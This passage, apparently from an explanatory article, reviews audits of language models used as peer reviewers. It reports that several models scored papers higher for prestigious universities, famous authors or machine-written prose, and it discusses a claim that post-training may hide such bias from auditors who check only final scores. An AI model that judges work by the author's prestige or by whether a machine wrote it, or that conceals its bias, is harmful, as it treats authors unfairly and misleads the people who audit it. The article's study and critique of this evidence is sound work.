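| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 | 7.4 | not reported | not reported |

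Each model has 64,512 comparisons (256 for each of 252 papers), but these are not independent, because each review appears in 16 of them. Counting papers is a fairer test. The higher-ranked group came out ahead for between 64.5% of papers (DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B) and 94.2% (GPT-4o Mini), apparently excluding ties. None of the nine results is plausibly due to chance. The 2025 preprint of *Justice in Judgment*, which used 126 papers, found much the same pattern.

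### How many points a university is worth

A win rate measures how often one group scores higher, but not by how much, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues don't report an average difference in points. We can roughly estimate it for the hard ratings, which are whole numbers, so any two that differ are at least one point apart. In the pairs of reviews they print as examples, nearly all the ratings differ by one point, and a couple differ by two.

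If every comparison that wasn't a tie were decided by one point, the higher-ranked universities' average advantage on accepted papers would be 0.252 − 0.074, or about 0.18 points, for Gemini, 0.09 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.03 for Ministral. Margins of two points would double these figures. When Uchida let human reviewers at Cosyne see authors' names, the gap between papers from top-20 institutions and the rest grew by 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The models don't look much worse than people, but the conferences and institutions differ, so this doesn't show that the models are fairer.

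Small differences can still change decisions about papers near the acceptance threshold. To measure this, the team had the models rate the papers with no author line and used ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7% to set a threshold for each model. They then added an author line and counted the decisions that changed.

QwQ accepted 21.4% of the papers that had previously fallen short when they listed a higher-ranked university, and 17.5% when they listed a lower-ranked one. Most of the change came from adding any author line at all, and only about 4 percentage points came from the better university. Among papers that had previously passed, QwQ rejected 3.2% with a higher-ranked university and 7.9% with a lower-ranked one, a gap of almost 5 points.

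In the four models for which the team reports these changes, the advantage of the higher-ranked universities ranged from 2.4 to 7.1 points. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found a similar effect in decisions by human area chairs. When a preprint had revealed who wrote a borderline ICLR paper, having no author from a top-25 institution carried a 3.4-point penalty. The gap in Huber and colleagues' experiment was much larger, at nearly 43 points, but they compared a Nobel laureate with a newcomer.

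### Does post-training hide the bias?

For Ministral, the higher-ranked university won 4.3% of the hard comparisons but 68.6% of the soft ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias and suggest that post-training may make a model's final answers look neutral while its internal scoring stays skewed. If they are right, an auditor who checks only the final scores could approve a biased model.

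The jump from 4.3% to 68.6% is misleading, though, because it mostly reflects a drop in ties. About 94% of Ministral's hard comparisons were ties, against 5% of its soft ones. Excluding ties, the higher-ranked university won 74% of the hard comparisons and 72% of the soft ones, so the final scores favored it just as strongly as the probabilities behind them did.

The same is true of the other models. The team reports soft ratings for seven models, separately for accepted and rejected papers, which makes 14 cases. In 12 of them, higher-ranked universities won a slightly smaller share of the untied comparisons under soft ratings than under hard ones. Hard ratings are whole numbers, so they can't show a change as small as 6.00 to 6.02. That would be true of any model, with or without post-training.

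Showing that post-training masks a bias would require testing the same model before and after post-training. If masking occurs, the hard ratings should become more even while the soft ratings stay uneven. All nine models in the audit had already been through post-training, so we can't tell from the results whether it reduced the bias, increased it or left it unchanged. The preference was still present in the final scores.

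Some of the bias was explicit in what the models wrote. When a paper was attributed to the University of Lagos, Gemini wrote that the affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints" and gave it a 6. The same paper got an 8 when it was attributed to Peking University. QwQ wrote of another paper, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

Such remarks don't reliably show what determined the score. In reviewing one paper, QwQ wrote that Savannah State might not be a top institution but that this shouldn't affect the review, and gave a 7, one point less than with Tsinghua. It made the same remark about Savannah State when reviewing another paper and again gave a 7, but this was one point more than with ETH Zurich.

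### When a soft difference matters

If an editor asks a model for one review and the model always picks the most probable score, a paper that gets a 6 under either university's name is not disadvantaged. But operators often let models choose partly at random. In the invented example, the paper would then get a 7 in 30% of reviews if it came from university X, but in only 20% if it came from the lower-ranked university. The author from the lower-ranked university would seem to have had worse luck.

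Averaging several reviews of the same paper would not help, because it moves the score towards the soft rating. The difference between 6.00 and 6.20 would then show up in the scores and could affect the ranking. A conference that ranked thousands of papers by such averages might separate some by a few hundredths of a point.

The practical effect depends on how large the soft differences are. A typical lead of 0.02 points would affect only papers that were almost tied, while a lead of 0.20 would affect many more. Ministral's 68.6% is compatible with either.

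### Seniority, publications and gender

Other details about the author often mattered more than the university. In one test, the team described the author as either a senior principal investigator or an undergraduate. Gemini gave the senior researcher a higher hard rating for 46.0% of accepted papers from lower-ranked universities, and gave the undergraduate a higher one for 6.3%. The team tested each of the nine models on accepted and rejected papers from both groups of universities. The senior researcher got the higher rating more often in every case but one, where Llama 3.1 70B favoured each equally often.

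In another test, the author had either 100 publications at top venues or none. The models favoured the prolific author in between 6% and 52% of comparisons, depending on the model and the group of papers, and the unpublished author in no more than about 11%. GPT-4o Mini showed the largest effect, favouring the prolific author for 52.4% of accepted papers from lower-ranked universities and never favouring the unpublished one.

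These contrasts are extreme, and a title page doesn't normally list the author's publication count. A model may treat such an unusual detail as relevant because someone chose to include it.

The gender results are much less consistent. The team used four male and four female English names, such as John Smith and Mary Smith, and listed each author at either MIT or Gondar. QwQ mostly favoured women. For rejected papers from MIT, the female author won 18.8% of comparisons and the male author 11.9%. Mistral Small also favoured women, especially at Gondar, while Llama 3.1 8B leaned slightly towards men in several groups.

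The gender results are fragile. For rejected papers from MIT, men won 20.0% of Gemini's comparisons and women 13.6% in the preprint, but with twice as many papers the figures were 15.2% and 15.3%. Gemini's preference for higher-ranked universities on rejected papers barely changed. Higher-ranked universities won 28.6% of comparisons and lower-ranked ones 9.3% in the preprint, compared with 26.9% and 7.6% in the larger sample.

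Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that some models may favour women because post-training overcorrected for social bias. That is possible, but the team tested no model before post-training, which also weakens the masking claim. They also used only four names for each gender, so some of the effect could come from particular names.

### Do newer models do better?

All nine models are old by the standards of December 2026, and most are small. Three have 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest whose size is public has 70 billion. A larger or more capable model might be less affected by the author line, but it might also have learned more about which universities and people are prestigious.

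Some evidence supports the second possibility. On accepted papers, leaving out ties, the higher-ranked university won 67% of soft comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B and 60% with Llama 3.1 8B. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four older models score abstracts with and without an invented CV or a famous author's name. This information affected the smaller models' scores less than the larger models' scores.

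*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, and found a more reassuring result. The models reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which were too recent to be in their training data. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with no author, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an obscure one. Pixtral's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi concluded that affiliation had no effect.

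This conflicts less with the nine-model audit than it seems to. The gaps between prestigious and obscure affiliations were 0.06 and 0.05 points, within the range of the rough estimates above, from Ministral's 0.03 to Gemini's 0.18. Alharbi's experiment may also have made an effect harder to find. The obscure universities were fictitious, so they had no bad reputation that could lower the scores. Both models also gave almost every paper a high score, averaging at least 7 even for papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4, which left little room for prestige to make a difference.

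Newer models have, by contrast, responded to affiliation, though even these date from 2025. In Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's study of applicants, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored people from MIT 0.30 points above those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, the same gap as the much older Llama 3.1 8B. For papers, the newest evidence is in *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 raised scores by 0.25 points for a prestigious affiliation and cut them by 0.72 for an obscure one. That total gap of 0.97 points is several times larger than the estimates for the older models. The studies presented affiliations differently, so this doesn't prove that the bias is growing, but it gives no reason to expect the bias to disappear as models improve.

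## Changing the author's name and university in economics and across the sciences

The ICLR audit covered a single field and usually changed the author's name and university together. An experiment on economics papers tested each separately. *Can AI solve the peer review crisis in economics?* (2025), a notice from the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA), describes an early version by Pat Pataranutaporn, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Pattie Maes that used 30 papers. The team later expanded it to 330 papers, three from each of 110 economics journals.

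### A name or a university, but not both

Each paper had 27 versions. One gave no information about the author, six gave only a university, and 20 gave only a name. Ten names belonged to real economists, five men and five women from the top of the rankings kept by RePEc, an online index of economics research. The other ten were invented. Three universities (MIT, Harvard and the London School of Economics) have world-famous economics departments. The other three (Cape Town, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Chulalongkorn in Thailand) are respected nationally but less well known for economics.

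Four models rated every version once, for 8,910 ratings per model. Each model was prompted to act as a reviewer for one of the top five economics journals and choose a number from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is), with 3 meaning a major revision and 4 a minor one. The table shows how many points, on average, each piece of information added to or subtracted from the anonymous version's rating.

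| Author information | GPT-4o Mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent man | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Prominent woman | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented man's name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented woman's name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
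| London School of Economics | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Nanyang | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Chulalongkorn | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Fame had the largest effect on three of the models. A prominent man's name raised GPT-4o Mini's ratings by 0.39 points. It rated papers from the top 25 journals only 0.30 points higher than papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th, so the name mattered more than a large difference in journal rank.

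Famous names had almost no effect on Claude's scores, but universities did affect them. Its scores for MIT and Chulalongkorn differed by 0.26 points, the widest gap among the four models. A test that changed only the names would have missed this bias.

Other models may not be affected by either cue. The two that Alharbi tested gave much the same scores and caught planted errors at about the same rate, whatever affiliation the paper listed. An editor can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

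All three famous departments are in the United States or Britain, and the other three universities are in Africa and Asia, so the models may have been reacting to the country as well as to the department's reputation.

The team also reports a penalty for prominent women, whom three of the models rated 0.05 to 0.10 points below prominent men. This is weak evidence of gender bias because the five men may be more famous than the women. The invented names are a cleaner test because none of them is famous, and with those names the same three models rated women very slightly higher than men.

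The table also cannot fully separate the effect of being famous from the effect of being an economist, because the invented names did not belong to any economist. The team's earlier version of the study did include lesser-known economists, and the models rated papers higher under the prominent economists' names.

### Do the models recognise good economics?

In a separate experiment, the team removed all author and journal details from 1,220 papers. They took ten from each of 100 ranked journals and 100 from unranked open-access journals, and had language models write the other 120. The same four models then rated every paper three times.

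All four models gave lower ratings to papers from lower-ranked journals. Papers from the unranked journals scored roughly 0.8 to 1.2 points below those from the top 25. Differences among the ranked journals were about half a point or less.

The models ranked papers plausibly, but they were still far too generous. Llama's average rating was 5.72 out of 6, which amounts to recommending nearly every paper for publication in a top-five journal. For more than 90% of the papers from ranked journals, none of the models recommended rejection. An editor could correct for this by setting a higher threshold, but only if the scores were spread out enough, and Llama's hardly were.

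The order did depend on the body of the paper. When the team gave Gemma only 1% of each text, about 120 words on average, its ratings barely varied with journal rank. They varied clearly with rank once Gemma had half the text.

This shows good judgement only if journal rank measures quality. The team concedes that it is an imperfect measure, since many papers in top journals attract fewer citations than papers in middling ones. A more awkward problem for a study of bias is that the journals themselves may favour prestigious authors.

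Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, analysed 110,303 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. *Science* accepted 11.6% of manuscripts whose corresponding authors worked at the most prestigious fifth of institutions, and 3.4% of those from the bottom two-fifths. After adjusting for topic, country, team size and gender, Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage of the most elite institutions was about three times as large when editors first screened manuscripts as after peer review. We can't tell from these data how much of the advantage is bias, because nobody measured the manuscripts' quality independently, and the data come only from general science journals. But they make it hard to treat publication in a top journal as a neutral judgment of a paper.

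The models didn't see any names, so favouritism towards names could not have directly affected their ratings. If editors accept weak papers by famous people, journal rank should be harder to predict from the text. An indirect effect is more worrying, because researchers at rich universities may have access to expensive data, write in a particular style and work on fashionable topics. A model that gave higher ratings for those features would reproduce the journals' ranking without judging the economics any better. Top journals may also improve papers through demanding revisions, in which case the models were rating the journal's work along with the author's.

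Some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data. The team chose recent publications to prevent this, but economists often circulate drafts years before publication, and in another audit GPT-4o Mini could identify who wrote recent papers even with the names removed.

The experiment therefore shows that models can sort economics papers roughly as the journals do. Showing that they sort by merit would require a measure of quality independent of the journals, such as blind expert ratings or replication results.

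### Ten papers, 40 names and four universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, extended the identity audit to other sciences and controlled for country by pairing universities that differ greatly in prestige but are in the same state. They paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles away.

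The team took ten research articles that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) published in early 2025, four from the physical sciences and three each from the biological and social sciences. They attributed each article to 40 invented authors at each of the four universities, making 1,600 combinations. The invented names suggested a gender and an Asian, Black, Hispanic or white background. GPT-4o Mini assessed each combination 50 times and each article with no author 50 times, for a total of 80,500 responses to each prompt.

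With five prompts, the audit collected 402,500 responses. Two prompts asked the model to act as a journal editor, score the paper from 1 to 100 and decide whether to reject it without review (a "desk rejection"). The other three gave the model recent abstracts from the field and asked it to act as a specialist reviewer, score the paper, write comments and recommend whether to reject it. Each request was separate, so the model had no memory of the paper from earlier requests.

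| | Harvard or Stanford | Bridgewater State or Stanislaus | No author shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | 82.5 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| Reviewer's score | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Desk rejections | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 6.4% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

### Does any name help?

Revealing an author's identity lowered the rate at which the model recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. Even authors from the less prestigious universities benefited. The model recommended rejecting 6.9% of their papers, compared with 8.2% of anonymous papers.

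This result is less certain than it sounds, because the model gave only 500 recommendations on anonymous papers, compared with 80,000 on named ones. It rejected 41 of the 500 (8.2%), which is seven or eight more than it would have rejected at the rate for named papers. In a simple comparison of the two rates, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

The regression in *Prestige over merit* makes the result look far more certain, but its margin of error is hard to trust. The calculation groups responses by author name, and the 500 anonymous responses presumably form one group. Because the regression also includes separate terms for prestige, gender and race, its estimate of 1.7 points is for a white man at Harvard or Stanford. The plain average over all named authors is 1.5 points.

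### The penalty for a less prestigious university

The comparison between universities is much more reliable, with 40,000 responses in each group. The model scored papers from the less prestigious universities 0.8 points lower (about 1%) as editor and 0.4 points lower (about 0.6%) as reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in all three fields and remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests the team ran.

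The effect on decisions was weaker. The reviewer recommended rejecting papers from the less prestigious universities 0.5 percentage points more often, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The difference was 1.6 points in biology and about zero in the physical and social sciences.

Howell and colleagues tentatively suggest that biology depends on well-equipped laboratories, so a university's name is a better clue to what its researchers can do. But the editor's scores don't fit this explanation, because the penalty there was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7%, compared with 1.1% in biology and 0.5% in the physical sciences. With only three or four papers per field, one unusual paper could account for the pattern.

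A single paper may account for all the desk rejections. The model desk-rejected papers only in biology, and the rate stayed at almost exactly 10% whoever the author was. This would happen if it rejected one of the ten papers nearly every time and never rejected the others. If so, the audit included no borderline paper for which a university's name could have changed the editor's decision.

Howell and colleagues argue that scoring a Harvard paper higher must be bias here, not a sensible use of information, because the text was identical and the affiliation therefore carried no information about the work. That is true for the experimenters, who knew that the versions matched. But the model was given one version at a time and couldn't check, for example, whether the authors had really collected their data, and a university's name might be a clue to that.

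A related defence is that an editor with limited space might reasonably hold out for stronger work from a famous laboratory. Howell and colleagues reply that the model had no queue of papers and no limit on how many it could accept. This answers the point about limited space, but it doesn't rule out that a name can be a clue to things a reader can't verify. Even so, the prompts asked for a judgement of the manuscript, so the penalty counts as reviewer bias.

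### Women at less prestigious universities

Gender alone made almost no difference, and race made almost none either. The statistically significant gaps, such as those in the editor's scores for women and in both scores for Black authors, were 0.3% or less.

Gender and prestige together gave a clearer result. The reviewer recommended rejecting women's papers 0.6 percentage points more often than men's at the two less prestigious universities, but 1.0 point less often at Harvard and Stanford. After the team corrected for multiple testing, neither gap was convincing by itself, but the 1.6-point difference between them was. The reviewer's scores followed the same pattern.

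So the model didn't disadvantage women in general, but a prestigious university seemed to matter more for a woman than for a man. An audit that averages over universities would miss this, which is a good reason to test combinations of cues. However, the result comes from one model and ten papers.

### What a model assumes about academic careers

To look for the source of these preferences, Howell and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nano, another small OpenAI model, to invent five realistic academic CVs for each of the 1,600 combinations of name, university and field.

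In the 8,000 CVs, academics at Harvard and Stanford had on average 39 publications, while those at the other two universities had 15, in less-cited journals. The model also listed academics at the prestigious universities as having tenure (a permanent post) far more often, although in reality tenure is more common at institutions that do less research.

Women had about 25 publications on average and men about 30. The model gave tenure to 31.1% of women and 54.6% of men. Among full-time staff at American institutions in 2022–23, the real figures were 40.8% and 53.7%, so the model exaggerated a real gap.

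The CVs can't establish that GPT-4o Mini marked papers down because it made the same assumptions about their authors. A different model wrote the CVs, and its prompt stated each person's gender, race and institutional prestige, whereas the review prompts gave only a name and a university.

The gender results also count against a simple link between a model's associations and its scores. A model can evidently associate men with longer publication lists without giving men's papers higher scores, since the gender gap was large in the CVs but almost absent from the reviews. Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training may have suppressed the effect of gender on judgements but not the effect of prestige, though like the ICLR team they did not test this.

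### What 402,500 responses can and cannot establish

With 50 assessments of every combination, a gap between men and women of only 0.15 points on the 100-point scale is statistically significant. The editor's 0.19-point preference for men is therefore significant, but no human editor could notice or act on a difference that small.

The repetitions also make the study look broader than it is. They measure very precisely how GPT-4o Mini treated these ten papers but provide little evidence of how it would treat other papers. The economics audit made far fewer requests but provides better evidence on this, because it used 330 papers.

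The ten papers were also unusually good, having already passed review at *PNAS*. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for unpublished work, where more papers are close to rejection. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since affiliation changed several per cent of decisions around the threshold in the ICLR audit. Finally, the version of GPT-4o Mini they used dates from July 2024, and affiliation has affected some newer models more strongly.

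### Are the models more biased than people?

The best human comparison for the economics audit's test of fame is the experiment by Huber and colleagues, in which reviewers judged a finance paper with a Nobel laureate, a newcomer or no one named as author. Numbering the human recommendations from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept) and averaging them puts the two studies on roughly similar scales. This comparison omits the models' results for prominent women because both authors named in the human experiment were men.

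| Evaluator | Famous man's name, compared with none | Unknown man's name, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (four-step scale) | +0.80 | −0.31 |
| GPT-4o Mini (six-step scale) | +0.39 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B (six-step scale) | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (six-step scale) | +0.23 | +0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (six-step scale) | +0.03 | −0.05 |

Human reviewers gave the famous author about twice the bonus that the most affected models did. They also penalized the unknown author, which the models hardly did. The models' scale has more steps, so each step should mean less, and the real difference may be larger than it appears in the table.

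This comparison calls for caution for several reasons. The human figures come from one manuscript and one extremely famous man, while the models' figures are averages across 330 papers and five economists. The human reviewers read an unpublished draft with obvious room for disagreement, and the models read finished articles. Llama rated most papers so close to 6 that a famous name could not have raised its ratings much. The economics team warns against a direct comparison for some of these reasons.

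Rejection rates are even harder to compare. They differed by nearly 43 percentage points between the laureate and the newcomer in the human experiment, and by 0.5 points between the two groups of universities in *Prestige over merit*. But GPT-4o Mini recommended rejecting fewer than 7% of the papers in *Prestige over merit*, so changing the university could not have lowered the rate by 43 points. The human experiment also varied only the author's fame, not the university.

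Odds ratios are less sensitive to the starting rate. In the WSDM experiment by Tomkins and colleagues, letting reviewers see that an author came from a top university multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.58. Using the rates in the table above, the odds that the model didn't recommend rejection were 1.08 times as high for a paper from Harvard or Stanford as for one from the less prestigious universities. This again suggests that the model was less biased than people, though the WSDM experiment compared reviewers who could and couldn't see names, while the model's experiment compared two kinds of university.

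The comparison changes with a different human benchmark. *Bias at the Borderline* reports that, among borderline ICLR papers with the same reviewer scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than the rest. This gap is about as large as the effect Howell and colleagues found, though some of it may reflect differences in quality that the scores missed.

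Even a single model's bias varies between audits. All three audits tested GPT-4o Mini, and its bias toward prestigious universities was roughly 1% of the scale's range at ICLR, 3% in economics and, in the editor's role, just under 1% for the *PNAS* papers. The audits used different universities, prompts and papers, any of which could explain the spread.

*The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 overview, points out that small biases can add up to large disparities because researchers are judged many times. If many journals used the same model, the same authors would be at a slight disadvantage each time, whereas human reviewers at least differ in whom they favour.

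On the evidence so far, an author's fame probably influenced these older models less than it influences people. The evidence on universities is too mixed to draw a similar conclusion. Howell and colleagues propose that the next experiment have people and models evaluate the same submissions under matched conditions.

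## Do AI reviewers prefer papers written by AI?

The audits described so far changed the name at the top of a paper but not the text. A conference can remove the name but can't hide the writing style, and language models now write part or all of many papers. If AI reviewers give higher scores to machine-written prose, researchers who write their own papers will be at a disadvantage even under double-blind review.

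Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text, or text by similar models, above equally good human text. It is hard to test for, mainly because a model that prefers machine-written text may be right that the text is better. A test therefore needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the model.

### Recognition or familiarity?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries of the same article, its own and one by another model or a person. The team had no human ratings of the summaries, but it could compare the models' choices. If GPT-4 chose its own summaries over Llama's 70% of the time, and Llama judged by the same standard, Llama would choose its own 30% of the time. The two figures added up to more than 100%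 for every pair of models, which a shared standard can't explain.

Models may favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with it. The team also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to whichever summary was labelled as their own. On the other set, and with Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference. The researchers accept that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

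The main rival explanation is familiarity. A model writes by choosing probable text, so its own writing is predictable to it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites an experiment by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to more predictable text, whoever had written it. On this account, a model can favour its own writing without recognising it. Familiarity could help anyone who used a model with a style similar to the reviewer's, whereas recognition would help only authors who used the same model as the reviewer.

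The best-known test on academic text supports the second account. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models the full text of about 100 papers without their abstracts, and had each model write new abstracts of roughly the original length. The models then saw the human abstract and a machine-written abstract of the same paper, and had to recommend one for a literature review. They chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time and GPT-3.5's 60%. Human research assistants chose them 61% and 49% of the time.

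People liked GPT-4's abstracts too, so only the 17-point difference between the models and the people suggests bias. That difference is uncertain because the human figures come from only six research assistants recruited through an online job board.

Żatuchin reanalysed the data to see whether each model favoured its own abstracts. The models chose their own abstracts over the human ones 60.5% of the time, and other models' abstracts 61.5% of the time. An own-model advantage of five points would probably have shown up in the data. The models seem to have favoured machine-written text in general. Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the answer, but the underlying counts are public. Some other studies that Żatuchin cites do find that models favour the output of closely related models, by 3 to 12 points.

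### A simulated conference

Choosing between two abstracts is very different from reviewing a paper. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the whole process, with AI systems as both authors and reviewers. The study first appeared in October 2025, and its current version uses reviewer models from 2026.

The team started with 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics. For comparison, a "research agent" built on two DeepSeek models took keywords from the human papers, searched the literature, came up with ideas, designed experiments and wrote full papers. The agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. The team capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper so that the AI papers couldn't score higher by claiming larger ones.

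A "review agent" then played three reviewers, the authors replying to them, and an area chair. Each reviewer scored the paper before and after the reply, and the area chair scored it once. A paper was accepted if these seven scores averaged at least 6.

| Reviewer model | Human papers, average score | Machine papers, average score | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
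| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The AI-written papers scored only 0.14 to 0.33 points higher, but many papers were close to the acceptance threshold, so acceptance rates differed by 9 to 24 percentage points. GPT-5.5 showed the largest score gap even though DeepSeek models had written the papers, which again looks more like a preference shared across models than a bias toward a reviewer's own model family.

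These gaps are evidence of bias only if the machine-written papers were no better than the human ones. To check, the team gave pairs of papers to 13 annotators with graduate-level computer science training, without saying who wrote them. Two annotators judged each pair. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

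This disagreement doesn't by itself show that the AI reviewers were biased, because the team chose the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the machine paper. All reviewers make random errors, so the most extreme pairs will include many in which the AI reviewer happened to overrate the machine paper or underrate the human one. People would tend to disagree with those verdicts even if the AI reviewer had no bias. A random sample of pairs would have been a fairer test.

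The sample was also tiny, with two annotators judging each of 15 pairs. The percentages correspond to 17 judgements for the human paper, 10 for the machine paper and 3 ties. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four. Three of the annotators were co-authors of the study. The team had also removed figures and references from the papers, which may have hurt the human papers more.

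Part of the gap may also come from what the papers were about. Most of the human papers that never reached the threshold, even after five rounds of revision, exposed failures or risks of AI systems. The team found that AI reviewers scored papers of this kind 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers that proposed new methods and had the same scores from human reviewers. The research agent tended to produce more positive ideas, so its papers may have benefited from their message as well as their prose. Prose does seem to matter, since Baumann, Pei and colleagues also raised AI reviewers' scores by having a model rewrite the papers (*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, 2026).

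### The apparent favouritism in real reviews

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three big machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from a language model, and counted a paper or review as LLM-assisted if the share was above 15%. The LLM-assisted texts were mostly written by people who used a model to some extent, rather than by a model alone.

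The main analysis covers 74,414 pairs from ICLR in 2024 and 2025. Let P be 1 if the paper is LLM-assisted and 0 if it isn't, and let R be the same for the review. The team fitted this equation:

rating = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃(P × R) + an adjustment for research area

Here β₁ is the difference that LLM assistance in the paper makes when the reviewer used no LLM, and β₂ is the difference that assistance in the review makes for a human paper. The last coefficient, β₃, measures any extra kindness when both are LLM-assisted. The estimates were β₀ = 5.145, β₁ = −0.962, β₂ = 0.253 and β₃ = 0.376, which give the following ratings for a paper in the baseline research area:

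| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.15 | 5.40 | +0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.18 | 4.81 | +0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave both groups of papers higher scores than human reviews did, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers than for human-written ones. Human reviewers rated the LLM-assisted papers almost a full point lower (left-hand column), so the two groups probably differed in quality, and the larger increase may not be favouritism.

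Suppose human reviewers give every weak paper a 3 and every strong paper a 6. Suppose LLM-assisted reviewers give weak papers a 4 and strong papers a 6, regardless of who or what wrote them. Suppose also that 20% of human papers are weak, compared with 60% of LLM-assisted papers.

| | Weak papers | Strong papers | Average human review | Average LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
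| 100 human papers | 20 | 80 | 5.4 | 5.6 | +0.2 |
| 100 LLM-assisted papers | 60 | 40 | 4.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 |

These invented reviewers have no preference for machine-written text, yet they appear to favour it by an extra 0.4 points, about the same as the real reviewers. The whole effect comes from their leniency towards weak papers.

The real data partly fit this pattern. The team set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews. LLM-assisted reviews gave papers with a quality score of 3 or less about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, and gave better papers about the same scores. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of that weakest group but only 2.2% of the strongest.

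The real imbalance is smaller than the invented one, though. By the team's counts, about 52% of LLM-assisted papers were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of human papers. Multiplying that difference by 0.45 points of leniency gives a gap of about 0.11 points, so leniency towards weak papers probably can't explain all of the 0.38-point gap.

### Two reviews of the same paper

Another part of the gap comes from comparing different papers. In the regression, the LLM-assisted papers with LLM-assisted reviews are not all the same papers as those with human reviews, and one set may have been better.

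Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at the 10,945 papers that had at least one human review and one LLM-assisted review, and compared the average ratings of the two kinds for each paper. The LLM-assisted ratings were higher by an average of 0.340 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.244 points for human papers. The extra boost for LLM-assisted papers had shrunk from 0.38 to 0.10 points, and was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

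The remaining 0.10 may not be favouritism either. Comparing two reviews of the same paper holds its quality fixed, but the LLM-assisted group still contains more weak papers, so leniency towards weak papers still raises the group's average. This alone would produce a gap of 0.11, according to the rough calculation above. When the team compared only papers of similar quality, the extra leniency towards LLM-assisted papers was +0.04, +0.08, −0.09 and +0.37 points, from the weakest group to the strongest, and none was statistically significant. The +0.37 is based on only 29 LLM-assisted papers.

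Most of the apparent favouritism disappears under better comparisons, but small samples make it hard to rule out entirely. Some of the team's results still suggest favouritism. Among papers of middling quality, the regression found significant extra leniency of about 0.5 points. At NeurIPS in 2025 it found 0.18 points on a six-point scale, also significant (p = 0.031), although the main text describes the NeurIPS results as null. Among accepted ICLR papers the estimate was 0.13, with a margin of error that included both zero and the original 0.38.

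### Reviews generated entirely by a model

A reviewer who used a language model may have chosen the score themselves and asked the model only to tidy the wording. To test a model without human involvement, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It rated human-written papers 1.62 points higher than the real reviewers had, and LLM-assisted papers 2.25 points higher. This 0.63-point gap was statistically significant and more than six times as large as the gap in the comparison of real reviews.

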